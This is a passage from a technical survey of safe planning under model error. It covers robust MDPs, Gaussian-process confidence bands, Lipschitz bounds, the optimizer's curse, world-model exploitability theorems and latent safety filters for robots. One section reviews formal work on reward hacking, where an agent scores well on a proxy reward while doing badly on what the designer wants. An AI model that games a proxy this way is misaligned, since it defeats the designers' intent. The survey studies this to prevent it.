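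The idea dates from the 1970s and became an active field after 2005, when Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, published treatments of it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a textbook account. If the true model is in the set, the policy's true value can't be lower than its worst-case value over the set. When the designer builds the set from random data, the probability that the policy achieves at least this worst-case value is therefore at least the probability that the set contains the true model.

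Suppose the designers of the robot beside the ledge know only that its slip rate lies between 0 and 0.003. The worst model in the set has a rate of 0.003 at every step, which gives a risk of 2.96% over ten steps. The robust planner rejects the route, regardless of the best single estimate of the slip rate.

For larger problems, the planner solves a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, the standard equation that links the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

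v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that the designer considers possible after action a in state s. The planner starts with a guess for v, computes the right-hand side in every state, and repeats with the new values. Each round multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ.

The inner minimum works like the opponent in shielding and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, except that this opponent picks probabilities instead of outcomes. Designers often define 𝒫(s, a) as all distributions within some distance of an estimate. If they use total variation distance with radius δ, the opponent's best choice is easy to find. The opponent moves probability δ from the most valuable next states to the least valuable state in the entire state space. It can therefore send a robot over the ledge from the middle of the room.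 To prevent this, the designer has to exclude impossible transitions from the set, which requires the same knowledge as building a shield.

The worst-case equation picks the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the true distribution after one state and action places no restriction on the distribution after any other. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the field's founding papers with proving the equation valid under this assumption. Later work weakened the assumption to s-rectangularity, which requires independence only between distributions in different states. The best policy may then need to choose actions at random.

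Without rectangularity, planning becomes much harder. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. He proves this by showing that a fast method could also be used to determine whether any given network contains a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The best policy may also need to depend on past events, because the planner can learn from early outcomes which model in the set is the real one.

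Rectangularity leads to excessive caution. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes that transition probabilities in different states often depend on the same underlying factors, and that a rectangular set leaves out this dependence. Suppose a robot walks along a path with a drop on its left for the first half and on its right for the second half. A steady wind blows from one side, but the designer doesn't know which. Either way, the wind endangers the robot on only one half of the path, where it causes a 1% risk of a fall. With a rectangular set, the opponent can reverse the wind halfway, so the calculated worst-case risk is nearly 2%. The overestimate grows as more parts of the route depend on the same wind.

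Large problems also need large sets, because the guarantee requires the set to be right for every state-action pair. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 independently estimated pairs, a designer needs about 99.995% confidence in each.

### Safe planning with Gaussian processes

A robust Markov decision process needs an uncertainty set for every state and action, which is impractical when the state varies continuously. Many control researchers instead use Gaussian processes, a method for learning a function from examples using an assumption about how similar the outputs are at nearby inputs. The researcher expresses this assumption as a formula called the kernel. The method computes a mean prediction μ and a standard deviation σ for every input from the recorded transitions. The standard deviation is small near the recorded inputs and grows with distance from them.

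The mean and standard deviation define a confidence band, μ ± βσ. Theorists have proved that if β is large enough, the true function lies inside the band at every input simultaneously, with a probability the designer chooses. A planner that is safe for every function in the band is safe on the real machine with that probability.

Koller, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and Krause turned this into a planner in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, published in 2018. The designer supplies a rough model of the machine, and a Gaussian process learns the difference between this model and the recorded motion. The planner works as follows:

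1. It measures the current state and proposes a sequence of actions.
2. It computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the machine could reach after the first action, for any function in the band.
3. It computes a second ellipsoid that contains every state the machine could reach from any point in the first one, and continues in this way to the end of the sequence.
4. It accepts the sequence only if all the ellipsoids avoid the failure set and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set. This is a region in which a backup controller is known to keep the machine safe forever.
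5. The machine carries out the first action, and the planner starts again. If it finds no acceptable sequence, the machine carries out the rest of the last accepted one and then switches to the backup controller.

The last two steps ensure that the machine always has a complete safe plan in reserve, whereas in ordinary replanning a new plan may come too late to prevent a crash. If the band is correct, the planner satisfies the safety constraints at all times, including while it explores to improve its model.

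The method needs a backup controller and a terminal safe set before any learning begins, which is realistic for a pendulum that starts near a resting position. The ellipsoids also grow with each step, for the same reason as the errors in the Lipschitz bound. Feedback corrections during the plan slow this growth, but the planner may still find no acceptable sequence if it plans too far ahead.

A year earlier, Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause used the same kind of band in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* to enlarge, trial by trial, the region from which a controller provably brings a system back to rest.

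### The norm behind the confidence band

The proof that the band is correct needs a value for β, which depends on an upper bound on the function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel defines. The data doesn't provide this bound. The RKHS norm roughly measures how sharply a function bends, relative to what is typical for the kernel. A function that bends more sharply than the bound allows can leave the band between two recorded points.

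Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examine how the SafeOpt family of algorithms handles this number in practice. These algorithms adjust a machine's settings by trial and error and use a confidence band to avoid unsafe settings. They report that implementations typically replace the theoretical band with rules of thumb, which invalidates all the safety guarantees. They also call the assumed norm bound a central obstacle to real-world use. This criticism also applies to the planner of Koller and colleagues, which needs the same kind of bound for the unknown part of the machine's motion.

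Rules of thumb for β are the easier problem to fix. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which a theoretically valid formula produced uncertainty sets only slightly larger than those from the usual guesses. But the formula still needs the norm bound, and the paper reports that there is no known way to derive one from typical engineering knowledge. An engineer may know a robot's mass and top speed, but not how to convert them into a bound on an RKHS norm. In numerical experiments, an invalid norm bound led to significant safety violations.

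*PACSBO* (2024) explains that too high a bound makes the algorithm overly conservative, while too low a bound may let it try unsafe settings. If the bound is high enough, the algorithm may find no new setting that it can certify as safe.

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization". Its safety rule uses two numbers, a limit on the measurement noise and a Lipschitz constant for the safety function. Suppose a robot tries a setting and measures a safety margin of 5 cm. If the measurement can be wrong by at most 1 cm, the true margin is at least 4 cm. If changing the setting by one unit changes the margin by at most 2 cm, every setting within two units is safe. In their tests, LoSBO was safe and outperformed the state of the art on several classes of functions.

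*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the Lipschitz constant is also unknown, and that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm. The paper instead gives an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm, and proves that the whole procedure is safe with high probability. The objection is fair, but an engineer can judge whether a Lipschitz constant is plausible, because it describes how the machine behaves, for example "one more unit of gain moves the arm at most 2 cm closer to the wall". The RKHS norm is much harder to judge because it also depends on the kernel.

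### Lipschitz bounds for neural networks

Standard Gaussian processes are slow on large data sets because their computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. Researchers with more data often use neural networks instead, sometimes with an ensemble in place of the Gaussian process's standard deviation. A trained network does not provide a confidence band, but one line of work estimates a Lipschitz bound on its error.

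Knuth, Chou, Ozay and Berenson published the method in 2021, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. They estimate how quickly the difference between the network's prediction and the machine's true motion can change from one input to another. This rate is the Lipschitz constant of the error and is separate from K, which describes the motion itself. The planner may use the network only in a trusted region close to the recorded data. Suppose the network's error is at most 2 mm at every recorded point and changes by at most 0.1 mm for each millimetre between inputs. Within 10 mm of a recorded point, the error is at most 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 mm.

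To estimate the rate, Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of pairs of points and record the steepest change in each batch. They then fit a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these values. They use the upper limit of the fitted distribution, plus a margin for statistical uncertainty, as the Lipschitz constant. If the fit is appropriate, the constant is high enough with a probability the designer can choose.

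The trusted region directly guards against model exploitation because it keeps the planner away from places with no recorded data. Within the region, the planner must still leave enough room for the remaining model error. In simulations of a drone and a seven-joint robot arm, Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with one that used the same network but ignored the error bound. With the simpler planner, the robot could stray from its planned path and become unsafe.

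Their first version needs at least as many controls as state variables, so that feedback can correct an error in every direction within one step. Most machines don't meet this condition. A car, for example, can't move sideways to correct its position. Later in 2021, Chou, Ozay and Berenson removed the restriction in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics*. They train a feedback controller that pulls nearby trajectories together over time, which has the same effect as a K below 1 and keeps the accumulated error bounded. Their tests included a simulated task with 22 state variables, in which a robot manipulates a deformable object.

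In 2023 Knuth, Chou, Reese and Moore extended the approach to machines subject to random disturbances and tested it on real hardware, a small quadrotor and a wheeled robot. The comparison planners, which ignored model error and randomness, were unsafe.

The weak point of all three methods is the estimated constant. The statistical argument assumes that the steepest changes in the sampled batches are a good guide to the steepest change anywhere in the region. This is plausible for a drone in open air. But the edge of a table covers only a tiny part of the space of cup positions, and if no sample falls on either side of it, the estimate will miss the steepest change.

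### Who supplies the error bound

These proofs all assume a correct error bound instead of an exact model. This is an improvement, since many models are close to exact, but none is exact. However, someone has to supply the bound, and recorded data is not enough to establish it without a further assumption about regions where no data was collected.

Kearns and Singh need the weakest assumption because their algorithm estimates transition probabilities from counts. It treats a state as known only after trying every action there often enough for the estimates to be accurate, and it groups all other states together as unknown, with no reward. The resulting error bound holds with high probability, but the number of visits required for each state grows with the fourth power of the number of states. The algorithm deliberately seeks out unknown states to collect these visits, which is dangerous if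 some of those states are in the failure set. Kearns and Singh leave open how to extend the result to problems too large for counting, such as controlling a robot with a camera, which hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

A designer can use prior knowledge to cover unvisited states. In *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics*, Lefringhausen, Aziz Hanna and colleagues (2025) assume that the equations of motion are polynomials with unknown coefficients, and that the designer can assign probabilities to the possible coefficients in advance. They update these probabilities with noisy measurements and then sample many plausible systems. A program uses some of the samples to search for a barrier certificate, a function that proves the system stays in a safe region, and checks it on the rest. If the certificate passes, it holds for the real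 system with high probability.

That probability is only as reliable as the designer's initial beliefs. If those beliefs rule out the low friction of a wet floor, none of the sampled systems will have friction that low, and the check can pass without testing for it. The proof also requires independent samples. The sampling procedure approximates this by discarding its early output and keeping only some of the later samples.

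Data can refute some of these assumptions. For example, an assumed Lipschitz constant is too low if two recorded transitions, measured without noise, differ by more than it allows. No finite set of recordings can show that the constant is high enough, because the dynamics may change more steeply between recorded points. The designer has to judge whether they do, which is easier for a drone in open air than for a robot that handles cups near the edge of a table.

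## Proofs that an imperfect model misranks plans

A planner that picks the plan with the best prediction tends to pick one that the model overrates, so it can choose badly even if the model's errors average out to zero.

Suppose the robot beside the ledge can choose among ten routes of ten steps each. All have a true slip rate of 0.003 per step, which makes them about three times as risky as the designers allow. The designers have logged 1,000 steps on each route and estimate its slip rate by the observed frequency of slips. A route looks acceptable if its log contains at most one slip. As before, the chance of this is about 20% for any given route. The chance that at least one of the ten looks acceptable is about 89%, in which case the planner takes a route that looks acceptable.

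The lowest of the ten estimates is on average about 0.0007, less than a quarter of the true rate. In 40% of cases at least one log contains no slips, and the planner predicts that that route is free of risk. Each estimate would average the true rate of 0.003 over many logs, so the error comes from picking the lowest.

### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, analysts rank options such as investments by their estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

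Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let e be an option's estimated value and v its true value. If x is the option with the highest estimate and y is the one with the highest true value, then

e(x) − v(x) ≥ e(x) − v(y) ≥ e(y) − v(y).

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than y, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than x. The left-hand side is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. When the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

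The disappointment can be large. In examples from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten, it is too high by 1.54. The effect shrinks when the true values differ, but not quickly. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time and is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) published the 0.54 figure as a correction to the original paper's 0.22.

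The effect is weaker when the routes share errors. If all ten routes have the same floor and the designers use a single log of 1,000 steps for all of them, the estimates rise and fall together, and the chance of accepting a dangerous route is 20% instead of 89%. A neural world model falls between shared and independent errors, because one network makes all the predictions but its errors differ from place to place.

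Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior beliefs, which pulls extreme estimates towards typical values. Suppose the designers give their earlier experience with similar routes the same weight as a log of 1,000 steps with three slips. A new log with no slips in 1,000 steps then gives a combined estimate of three slips in 2,000 steps, or 0.0015, and the planner rejects the route. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. If the designers' earlier experience came from dry floors and the new floor is wet, the correction will be too small.

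### Planner overfitting

A similar problem in machine learning is overfitting, in which a flexible program fits chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it "planner overfitting" when a planner tunes its behaviour to the errors in its model. Researchers usually reduce overfitting through regularization, which means restricting what the program can choose.

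One way to restrict a planner is to shorten its horizon by lowering its discount factor. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor γ₀ that defines the task from the discount factor γ that the planner uses. They fix the reward function and count the policies that could be optimal under some transition model. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy (barring ties) and errors in the model can't affect the choice. As γ rises, the set gains policies and never loses any. For a problem with ten states and two actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. With a longer horizon, model errors can therefore change the planner's choice in more ways.

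Jiang and colleagues also bound the loss from planning with an estimated model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − α the loss is at most

(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2/(1 − γ)²) √(ln(2SAN/α)/(2n)).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of recorded samples of each action in each state. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The second term is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data, so the best horizon gets longer as data accumulates.

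They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and γ₀ = 0.99. The planner learned its model from between 5 and 50 recorded trajectories of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor averaged below 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. The bound is a poor numerical prediction. Arumugam and colleagues evaluated it for the same kind of problem and found that it gave γ = 0 as the best value for anything under 50,000 samples, whereas actual planners did better with intermediate values even with far less data.

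A shorter horizon is one case of a more general result. Arumugam and colleagues prove that if a planner searches only a restricted set of policies, its loss is at most the gap in value between the best policy in the set and the best overall, plus twice the largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set. Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and raise the second. They also tried two other restrictions, both of which reduced overfitting. In one, the planner chose the best policy assuming that some of its actions would be replaced by random ones, which makes it harder to rely on a precise sequence of mispredicted events. In the other, it used simpler policies to land a simulated spacecraft.

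These restrictions improve average performance but don't guarantee safety. With γ = 0.6, a fall ten steps ahead has 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one. The planner relies less on doubtful predictions about the distant future, but it also gives little weight to correct predictions of distant danger.

### A definition based on reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives model exploitation a formal definition. It holds the reward function, the starting distribution and the discount factor fixed and considers a set Π of policies. Two transition models P and P̂ are exploitable if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

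J(π) > J(π′) under P, and J(π′) > J(π) under P̂.

Suppose the robot earns 1 for completing its route, loses 50 if it falls, and can stay where it is for a value of 0. With the true slip rate of 0.003, the route has a value of about −0.5, so staying put is better. With a learned slip rate of 0.001, the route appears to have a value of about +0.5. The learned model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order, and a planner using it sends the robot out.

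The simulation lemma bounds the error in a model's estimate of a policy's value, whereas this definition concerns only how the model ranks policies. A model can get every value wrong and still lead a planner to the best policy, so the paper treats preserving the ranking as the natural notion of safety for a world model.

That notion is too weak for the safety limits in earlier sections, which are absolute and so require correct risk values as well as a correct order. Suppose a model assigns a slip rate of 0.001 to all ten routes when the true rate is 0.003. It ranks no pair of routes in the wrong order, because all ten are equally dangerous. Yet a planner told to keep the risk below 1% would accept any of them and exceed the limit threefold.

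### Why reversals are almost unavoidable

The main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open subset, meaning they include some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On any such set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In practice, a learned model will almost certainly meet neither exception, so it will rank some pair of policies wrongly.

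The theorem implies that even good policies get misranked, so a planner cannot avoid the problem by considering only those. The set of policies whose value is within any fixed margin of the best contains an open subset, because a slight change to the best policy lowers its value only slightly. The set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that take one action with at least 99% probability in every state, also contains an open subset. Both sets therefore contain misranked pairs.

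The proof compares gradients. A policy's value satisfies a system of linear equations whose coefficients depend on the action probabilities. Solving the system gives the value as a ratio of two polynomials in those probabilities, so the value changes smoothly as they change. At each policy, the gradient is the direction in which the value rises fastest. There is one gradient under P and another under P̂, and three cases are possible:

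1. The gradients point in different directions that are not exactly opposite. Some direction then raises the value under P and lowers it under P̂. A small step forwards and a small step backwards along it give two policies that the models rank in opposite order.
2. The gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Following either one produces a reversal in the same way.
3. The gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero. Because the values are ratios of polynomials, this agreement extends from the subset to all policies. One value is then a strictly increasing function of the other, so the models rank all policies identically.

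For example, suppose two action probabilities can vary, and the gradients of the value are (1, 0) under P and (1, 1) under P̂. Moving in the direction (1, −2) raises the value under P at a rate of 1 and lowers the value under P̂ at a rate of 1.

The example also shows how small a reversal can be. If the second gradient is (1, 0.01), the models almost agree. A reversing direction still exists, for example (1, −200), but it is nearly perpendicular to both gradients. For each unit of distance along it, the value rises by only 0.005 under P and falls by 0.005 under P̂. Under the theorem, this reversal counts as exploitation, just as misranking a safe route and a fatal one does. The paper calls the definition restrictive and expresses doubt that small, rare reversals matter for safety in practice.

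### Reward hacking and finite sets of policies

The definition adapts one from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). Reward hacking means doing well on a proxy reward, an imperfect measure of success, while doing badly on what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with the transition model held fixed.

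In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If it counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two.

Skalse and colleagues proved that hacking is unavoidable in the same sense on policy sets that contain an open subset. Their proof used the linearity of a policy's value in the rewards. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so proving the result for world models required the new argument about gradients, which covers both cases.

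The two problems differ when the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues showed that in this case some proxy always differs from the true reward in a meaningful way but reverses no pair. They gradually change the true reward into one that reverses some pair, and stop when two policies first tie. The resulting proxy gives those two policies equal value, but never ranks the worse one higher. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the proof needs an extra condition, which is easy to satisfy in practice.

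No such general result holds for transition models. The paper's counterexample can be illustrated with two rooms and two buttons. A robot starts in either room with equal probability and earns 1 for pressing button A in the first room or button B in the second. The policy set contains one policy that always presses the right button, one that always presses the wrong button, and one that always presses A. However the robot moves between rooms, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. Every transition model therefore gives the same ranking, so no model both differs meaningfully from the true one and avoids reversals.

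A planner choosing among these three policies can't be misled, so the counterexample refutes a general theorem about finite sets but doesn't show that finite sets are dangerous. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a model to be imperfect without reversing the order of any two policies. This matters because a problem with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the main theorem doesn't apply to a planner that never randomizes.

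A designer can go further and consider only two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its proxy reward is not hackable relative to a set of only the optimized policy and a reference policy. A similar comparison could help with world models. If a planner's choice beats a trusted backup policy in the model by more than twice the bound on the model's value error, it is also better in reality.

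### The safe horizon

To set aside tiny reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J(π) − J(π′) > ε under P, and J(π′) − J(π) > ε under P̂.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that this can't happen on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2.

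The proof uses the tight form of the simulation lemma. Let B be its bound on the error in a policy's value, and suppose two policies π and π′ satisfy the two inequalities above. Adding the inequalities and rearranging shows that the errors in the values of π and π′ sum to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so such a pair can exist only if B exceeds ε. The formula for H gives the horizon at which B equals ε.

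With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires an error a hundred times smaller.

This rate depends on keeping the tolerance at 1 while the largest possible value grows from 11 to 101. If the tolerance is instead a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, the same bound allows ten times the horizon for a tenfold reduction in error:

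| Effective horizon | Largest δ with a tolerance of 1 | Largest δ with a tolerance of 1/11 of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 333 (Dreamer) | 0.000009 | 0.0003 |

A fixed tolerance suits a harm that is equally bad however long the robot works, such as a broken vase, while a fractional tolerance suits tasks where the designer cares about the share of reward lost.

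The paper uses a two-state example like Lobel and Parr's to show that any longer horizon would be unsafe for at least one problem. In the ledge version, the robot again earns 1 per step until it falls, but it can now walk on the left or the right. In reality, the left side is safe and the robot slips on the right side with probability δ at each step, but the model swaps the two sides. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, always walking on the left is worth 100 and always walking on the right is worth about 50, but the model predicts about 50 for the left and 100 for the right.

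Most errors do less damage than this, and δ is a poor guide to how badly a particular model will misrank plans. The paper also compares pairs of models for a small problem with three states, where values lie between 0 and 10. One pair had a δ of 0.81, a very large error, but its largest reversal was only 0.66. Another pair had a smaller δ of 0.64 but a much larger reversal of 4.35. The theorem allowed reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 respectively.

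### Applying the results to real planners

The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions in which the planner observes the state directly. The paper leaves continuous states and planning from images to future work. Extending the theorem to these cases may require new mathematics, but nothing suggests that reversals would be rarer with more states and actions.

The safe horizon is harder to apply because a single badly modelled state can determine δ, even if no sensible plan goes there. For the gripper model that was wrong by 1 mm, δ was 1, so the safe horizon with a tolerance of 1 is only two steps. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a more practical method that chooses a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the model's accumulated error around it. The method made learning considerably more efficient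 in experiments, but it doesn't provide a guarantee because it also learns its error estimates from data.

Proving that a misranked pair exists also doesn't prove that a planner will find it. Skalse and colleagues say of their own theorem that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. In their example, the proxy reward of an agent learning to wash dishes might undervalue solving climate change, but the agent is very unlikely to discover how to do that, so the mistake has no effect.

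The optimizer's curse is a reason to expect planners to find some of the harmful reversals, because choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome favours overrated plans. The risk grows with the number of candidates. If the errors in the estimates are independent, a planner that compares two of the routes beside the ledge has a 36% chance of finding at least one that looks acceptable. With 20 such routes, the chance is 99%.

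## Certificates computed inside a learned latent model

A designer can guard against overrated plans by placing a safety filter between the planner and the machine. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions can supply this filter, but they need equations of motion and a failure set defined by physical states. Nobody has such equations for sweets sliding in an open bag, so some researchers compute the filter inside a latent world model, where the states, transitions and failure set all come from data. The resulting certificate applies to the latent model, and it protects the machine only if the model is accurate enough and the latent state contains the information relevant to safety.

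### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets and must not spill any. The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded images and actions. For the bag, the recordings consisted of 1,000 trajectories of random motion, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with one.
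2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) on their latent states z. It learns to output a positive number for safe images and a negative number for failures.
3. Use trajectories imagined by the world model to train a safety value function V(z) and a backup policy. V estimates the lowest value that ℓ will reach if the robot does its best to avoid failure.
4. While the robot operates, predict the latent state that each proposed action leads to. If V is above a threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

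The classifier detects a failure only once it is visible, so the filter needs V for early warning. In a simulated task, an arm reached for a block standing between two others and knocked them over. V was already negative at step 14, when the two blocks began to tip, but the classifier's output did not turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen.

Training adjusts V until it satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ [average of V(z′)] },

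where z′ is the next latent state and the average runs over the model's predictions for action a. This differs from the Hamilton-Jacobi recursion in two ways. The average replaces the worst disturbance, so a rare bad outcome has little influence. Nakamura and colleagues note that a designer could use a more cautious measure instead, such as the worst of several sampled predictions. The discount factor γ is also new. It ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution, but it makes distant failures look less serious.

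Suppose ℓ is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on. At n steps before the failure, V equals 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, V is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away, even though nothing can prevent it. The sweets robot makes 15 decisions per second, so 69 steps would take under five seconds. Raising the threshold helps because the filter then intervenes earlier. Nakamura and colleagues use 0.3 on the robot, to allow for numerical errors and delays. With that threshold, the filter in this example would intervene up to 104 steps before the failure.

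The filter can protect only against failures that the world model can predict, so the training data must include spills. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all contain errors. Even a perfect solution for V would show only that the robot avoids failure as the model represents it.

### The margin for model error

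Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when a latent certificate also holds for the physical system. They use barrier functions. Suppose the controller keeps a function b(z) from falling faster than k b(z) in the latent model, as the barrier inequality requires. Two more quantities describe how model error affects b:

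- η is the largest difference, over all physical states under consideration, between how fast the latent state really moves and how fast the model predicts it will move.
- L is the Lipschitz constant of b.

Model error can then lower the rate of change of b by at most Lη, so the true rate is at least −k b(z) − Lη. This bound is zero when b(z) = −Lη/k, so b can't fall below that value if it starts at or above it. For the robot that drifted past a line on a sloping floor, L = 1, η = 0.1 metres per second and k = 1 per second, so the margin Lη/k is the 10 centimetres by which it could overshoot.

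The theorem's second condition is that no unsafe physical state has a latent state in the enlarged region where b ≥ −Lη/k. If both conditions hold, the physical system stays safe.

Like δ, η is a worst-case value, but training lowers only the average error. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated the consequences for a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 state variables into 8, and the controller uses three latent barrier functions. Over 547 steps near the gate, the largest model error was 2.46. The barrier for vertical clearance would have needed an allowance of about 2.7 to cover that error, but the controller allowed for only 0.36. The allowances for the other two barriers were also too small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not yet achieve a certified transfer. They mainly blame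 extreme swings of the load, near the edge of the training data. The true worst case may be higher, since 547 steps are only a sample.

A filter normally evaluates b only at the best estimate of the current state, which measurement noise can make wrong. In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues also evaluated b at every state compatible with the assumed measurement error. In 135 of 3,324 evaluations (4.1%), the best estimate passed but another possible state did not.

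### States with the same latent vector

An encoder discards information, so several physical states, together called a fibre, can produce the same latent vector. Lutkus and colleagues exclude a latent vector from the safe region if any state in its fibre is unsafe. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, instead measure how much safety varies within a fibre.

Let h(s) be the true safety margin of physical state s, where a negative value means that s is unsafe. The designer picks one reference state in each fibre and makes sure that b(z) is no higher than h at that state. F(z) is the largest amount by which h falls below its reference value at any state in the fibre that the system can reach, and F_max is the highest value of F over all fibres. With the conditions on b from the previous theorem, the true safety margin then always satisfies

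h(s) ≥ b(z) − F(z) ≥ −(Lη/k + F_max).

The first inequality follows from the definition of F, and the second from the result of Lutkus and colleagues.

Mootz and colleagues illustrate the bound with a two-variable system, which we can picture as a pan on a hotplate. A camera shows the hotplate's setting x but not y, the pan's temperature relative to the room. The temperature changes at the rate x − ay, where a determines how fast heat escapes. The true safety margin is h = 1 − x − 0.5y. The encoder keeps only the setting, so z = x. The latent barrier b(z) = 1 − z equals the true safety margin when the pan is in the reference state, at room temperature (y = 0).

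Suppose the setting stays at 0.5, a is 0.8 and the pan starts no hotter than 0.8. The pan's temperature moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8, and F(z) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The barrier value is 0.5, so the true safety margin is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The model error η is zero here because the latent model only has to predict the setting.

If heat escapes more slowly, the pan gets hotter but the barrier stays at 0.5. At a = 0.5 the temperature approaches 1, which leaves no safety margin, and at lower values of a the pan overheats.

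The right-hand side of the bound is negative, so the designer has to build the margins into the filter to guarantee safety. Suppose a is 0.8 again, but the setting can creep upwards by 0.05 per second more than the model predicts. Here L is 1, and if k is 0.5 per second, the margin for model error is 0.1. Adding the 0.4 for the fibre gives 0.5, so the filter has to enforce b ≥ 0.5, which limits the setting to 0.5. The creep can take the setting to 0.6, where a pan at the maximum temperature of 0.8 has a safety margin of 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, which is just safe.

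### An exact model that hides a failure

For some systems, F is infinite, so no margin is large enough. Suppose the pan contains a substance that releases more heat the hotter it gets. Then a is negative, say −0.1 per second. The controller leaves the hotplate off.

A pan that starts at exactly room temperature stays there with a safety margin of 1 forever, but if it starts 0.01 warmer, it heats up exponentially. After 53 seconds its temperature is 2 and its safety margin is zero, and the margin then falls without limit. In both cases the latent state stays at 0 and the barrier stays at 1. The latent model predicts that the setting will not change, which is exactly right, so η is zero.

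A monitor that uses only latent states and actions can't distinguish the two pans, because both produce the same latent states and actions at every moment. Even if it uses the whole history, it must either raise a false alarm for the first pan or miss the failure of the second. Comparing the model's predictions with the latent states that follow doesn't help, because the predictions are perfect. Disagreement within an ensemble of latent models can't reveal the failure either, because it also depends only on latent states and actions.

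This does not contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, because the theorem's second condition fails here. Every latent state corresponds to some pan hot enough to be unsafe.

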